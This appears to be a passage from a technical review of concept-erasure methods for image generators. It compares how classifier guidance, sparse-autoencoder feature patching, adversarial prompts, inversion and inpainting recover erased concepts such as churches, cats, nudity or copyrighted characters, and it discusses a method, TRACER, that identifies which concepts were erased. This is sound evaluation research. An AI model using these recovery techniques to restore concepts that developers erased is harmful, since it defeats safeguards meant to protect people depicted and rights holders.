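These scores come from an unsigned online summary of the paper by Lu and colleagues. The summary's other columns match the preprint, but it gives no results for ESD-u.

| Erasure method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance with extra noise |
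|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both kinds of help, UCE and ESD-x come close to the original model's usual 78%. According to the same summary, this combination recovers concepts better than any other test. Its results are also harder to interpret than those of the noise test, because the classifier itself contains information about the concept.

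To steer the model, the classifier has to learn what a partly formed image of a church looks like at each noise level. Its corrections apply to all 16,384 entries of the latent at every step, so they can carry more information about a church's appearance than inverted starting noise can. The steering may lead the model to a church it could already generate, or the classifier may supply part of the image.

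The scores do show that the classifier can't make every network produce the concept. The model erased with gradient ascent stays below 5%, although it still draws about half of the unrelated concepts. As with learned words, this difference between networks could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the edit counteracts the steering. The evaluator also tries 24 guidance strengths, so repeated attempts are a problem here too.

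To test the classifier, the evaluator could use it to steer a control model that never learned the concept. If the control produced churches, churches from the erased model would be weak evidence that it had retained the concept. A less expensive test would be to train the classifier on an invented animal and use it to steer an existing generator. Any images of the animal would show how much the steering can supply by itself.

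### Putting back the original model's activations

In their audit, Shi and colleagues take directions from the original model's activations and add them to the erased model's activations. They find these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ideally, each direction stands for a recognisable feature, such as fur.

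The researchers first generated matched images that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They kept a prompt and seed only if the original model produced the cat and the erased model didn't. About a fifth of all candidates failed because the erased model still produced the concept from an ordinary prompt. Of the 78 erased models tested, which covered 13 concepts and six methods, 67 had enough usable prompts.

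The researchers then choose three places in the denoising network and train an autoencoder on the original model's activations at each. From each autoencoder, they select ten features that respond strongly to the concept in the original model and weakly in the erased one. During generation, they add the original model's average response on those 30 features to the erased model's activations at every position and step. They fix the strength of this addition on separate scenes before testing.

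An erased model counted as recovered if the added features beat random features by at least 20 percentage points and passed a significance test. The researchers tried two rules for choosing the three places. Of the 67 models, 22 met the standard under the first rule and 37 under the second. Forty met it under at least one rule. These were 26 of the 28 models for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

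The audit has better controls than most image-based attacks. These are average success rates under the second rule:

| What the researchers added to the erased model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Selected features for the concept | 40% |
| The ten features with the largest response at each place | 22% |
| The plain average difference in activations | 20% |
| Selected features for a different concept | 4% |
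| Random features of the same strength | 2% |

The effect clearly depends on adding the right concept. But the researchers call this comparison exploratory because they based some design choices on the results and reused test scenes. In a new test with fixed settings, the method brought back cats in 7 of 48 images (15%) from a UCE model, while random features brought back none. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the rate is far below the 76% from the earlier scenes.

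A pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, was less convincing. The added features succeeded in 11 of 48 images and random features succeeded in 8, a gap of six percentage points with a standard error of about eight.

The detectors also accept some odd images, including cat fur without a cat. In a separate sample from the UCE model, human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. This is decent evidence that the method can restore recognisable cats and not just fur.

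It is less clear what the erased model contributes. The researchers add the same direction at every position, so the direction can't contain a cat's outline or place its ears. The network has to arrange those itself, which seems to me the best reason to think much of the knowledge is still in the weights. But the direction comes from a model that can draw cats, and it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

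Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention layers, and the audit recovered the erased concept from 35 of their 54 models. The sixth, ESD-u, changed only the other layers, and the audit recovered the concept from 5 of its 13 models. One plausible explanation is that the added features replace a signal that the edited cross-attention layers no longer provide, so the unedited layers generate the cat as before. If so, those layers hold residual knowledge in the ordinary sense.

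A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Adding the plain average difference brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in models where the selected sparse features mostly failed. An evaluator who had tried only the sparse features could have concluded that those styles were gone.

### Traces that name the erased concept

An evaluator can also learn about an erasure without generating images. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, which identifies the concepts a developer erased. It requires the original weights $W$, the edited weights $W'$ and a long list of candidate words, but no information about the erasure method.

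TRACER starts with the change in each layer, $\Delta W = W' - W$. For a layer that receives the word's encoding $x$, the size of the change in its response is

$$\|\Delta W\,x\|^2 = x^\top \Delta W^\top \Delta W\,x$$

An edit aimed at churches should give a large value for "church" and a small one for "bicycle". TRACER rescales the matrices $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ and adds them up across layers that receive the same kind of input, which gives a combined matrix $G$. It also reduces the components that most words share, since these would otherwise give many innocent words high scores. It then measures how much of the total change a set of words $S$ can explain:

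$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

$P_S$ keeps only the directions that the chosen words cover. TRACER adds the word that explains the most of what is left, repeats the search, and stops when the confidence for the best remaining candidate drops sharply. The researchers report that this takes seconds. On image models, they report that it is 150 to 137,000 times faster than membership inference (testing whether a model was trained on given data) or comparing generated images for every candidate.

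This could matter for privacy, because a developer who removes several people's faces at their request may not want to reveal who asked. But finding "church" this way is no evidence that the edited model can draw a church. Even an edit that removed every trace of churches from the weights would leave differences from the original model that pointed to churches, perhaps more clearly than a superficial edit would.

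The matrix $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ stays the same if every entry of $\Delta W$ changes sign. For example, the task-vector method moves the weights away from a version that draws more churches. A step of the same size towards that version would leave the same trace in the layers that read text, even though it would make the model draw churches more readily. The trace therefore shows that somebody edited the model's response to a word, but not what the model can still do.

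Unusual behaviour can also be a trace of the erased concept. If an erased model draws fewer churches than a generator that never learned them, its weights still distinguish churches in some way, and an evaluator could use the gap to guess what the developer erased. However, the model may have learned only to avoid anything that looks like a steeple.

### STEREO with and without pictures

For ESD and UCE, the results of tests without pictures are consistent with those of the image-based attacks. Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE models still encode their erased concepts, and the results from short adversarial prompts support this without supplying a picture. These findings corroborate the broader conclusion that Rusanovsky and colleagues drew from inversion, at least for ESD. They don't show that the reconstructions relied on that knowledge, because a model can retain the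 concept of a church and still copy the particular church supplied as input.

The agreement also has to hold for the same erased model and the same concept. Lu's classification rates are averages over objects, and an average of 30% could come from three objects that always return and seven that never do. An evaluator who uses one test to support another should compare their results concept by concept.

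STEREO is the difficult case. This table sets it beside ESD, with the tests that show the model the most at the bottom. The last row comes from Xiang's group and the others from Lu's, so the last row involves different erased models:

| Test | What the model receives from outside | ESD-x | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | The concept's name | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A short adversarial prompt | 21.0% | 3.7% |
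| Noise test | The name and random noise | 30.7% | 1.1% |
| Classifier guidance | Corrections from a classifier | 47.8% | 5.8% |
| Textual inversion | A word learned from 100 pictures | 65.9% | 6.3% |
| Completion after 10 steps | A latent from the original model | 54.8% | 21.2% |
| Inpainting | About 81% of a picture | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| TINA+ on tenches | Noise computed from a whole picture | 64% (ESD) | 66% |

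STEREO does far better than ESD-x in the first rows, but its advantage nearly disappears once the model receives most of a picture. STEREO may have stopped text from producing the concept without removing the visual knowledge. This would make sense, because its training searches for text embeddings that revive the concept. Most of the tests without pictures also use a prompt, so they may fail on STEREO for the same reason that ordinary prompts do.

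STEREO may instead have removed much of the concept, and the high scores at the bottom may come from reproducing the input picture. A model that had never learned churches would presumably also draw almost nothing of them from a prompt but copy one well from a picture. General damage may also explain part of the gap, since STEREO is worse than ESD-x at drawing unrelated concepts.

The classifier test comes closest to separating these readings because it acts on the latent rather than the text. If STEREO had left the visual knowledge intact, we might expect steering to recover more than 5.8%. The rise to 20.3% with extra noise suggests that some knowledge remained, although the classifier may account for part of the increase. If the edited model's response to the prompt was counteracting the classifier, repeating the test with an empty prompt would remove that effect.

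A simpler test would be to generate many images from random noise with an empty prompt, which checks directly for what Lu and colleagues call destruction. If the original model draws a church in 0.5% of these images, it would produce about 100 churches in 20,000 images, give or take 10. If the STEREO model produced 90, its weights would clearly still contain churches, because the test uses no picture, prompt or classifier that could have supplied them. If it produced five, the edit would have made churches much rarer without a prompt, though the model might still be able to draw one. The test would work for common objects, but Taylor Swift probably appears too rarely in unprompted images for anyone to count her.
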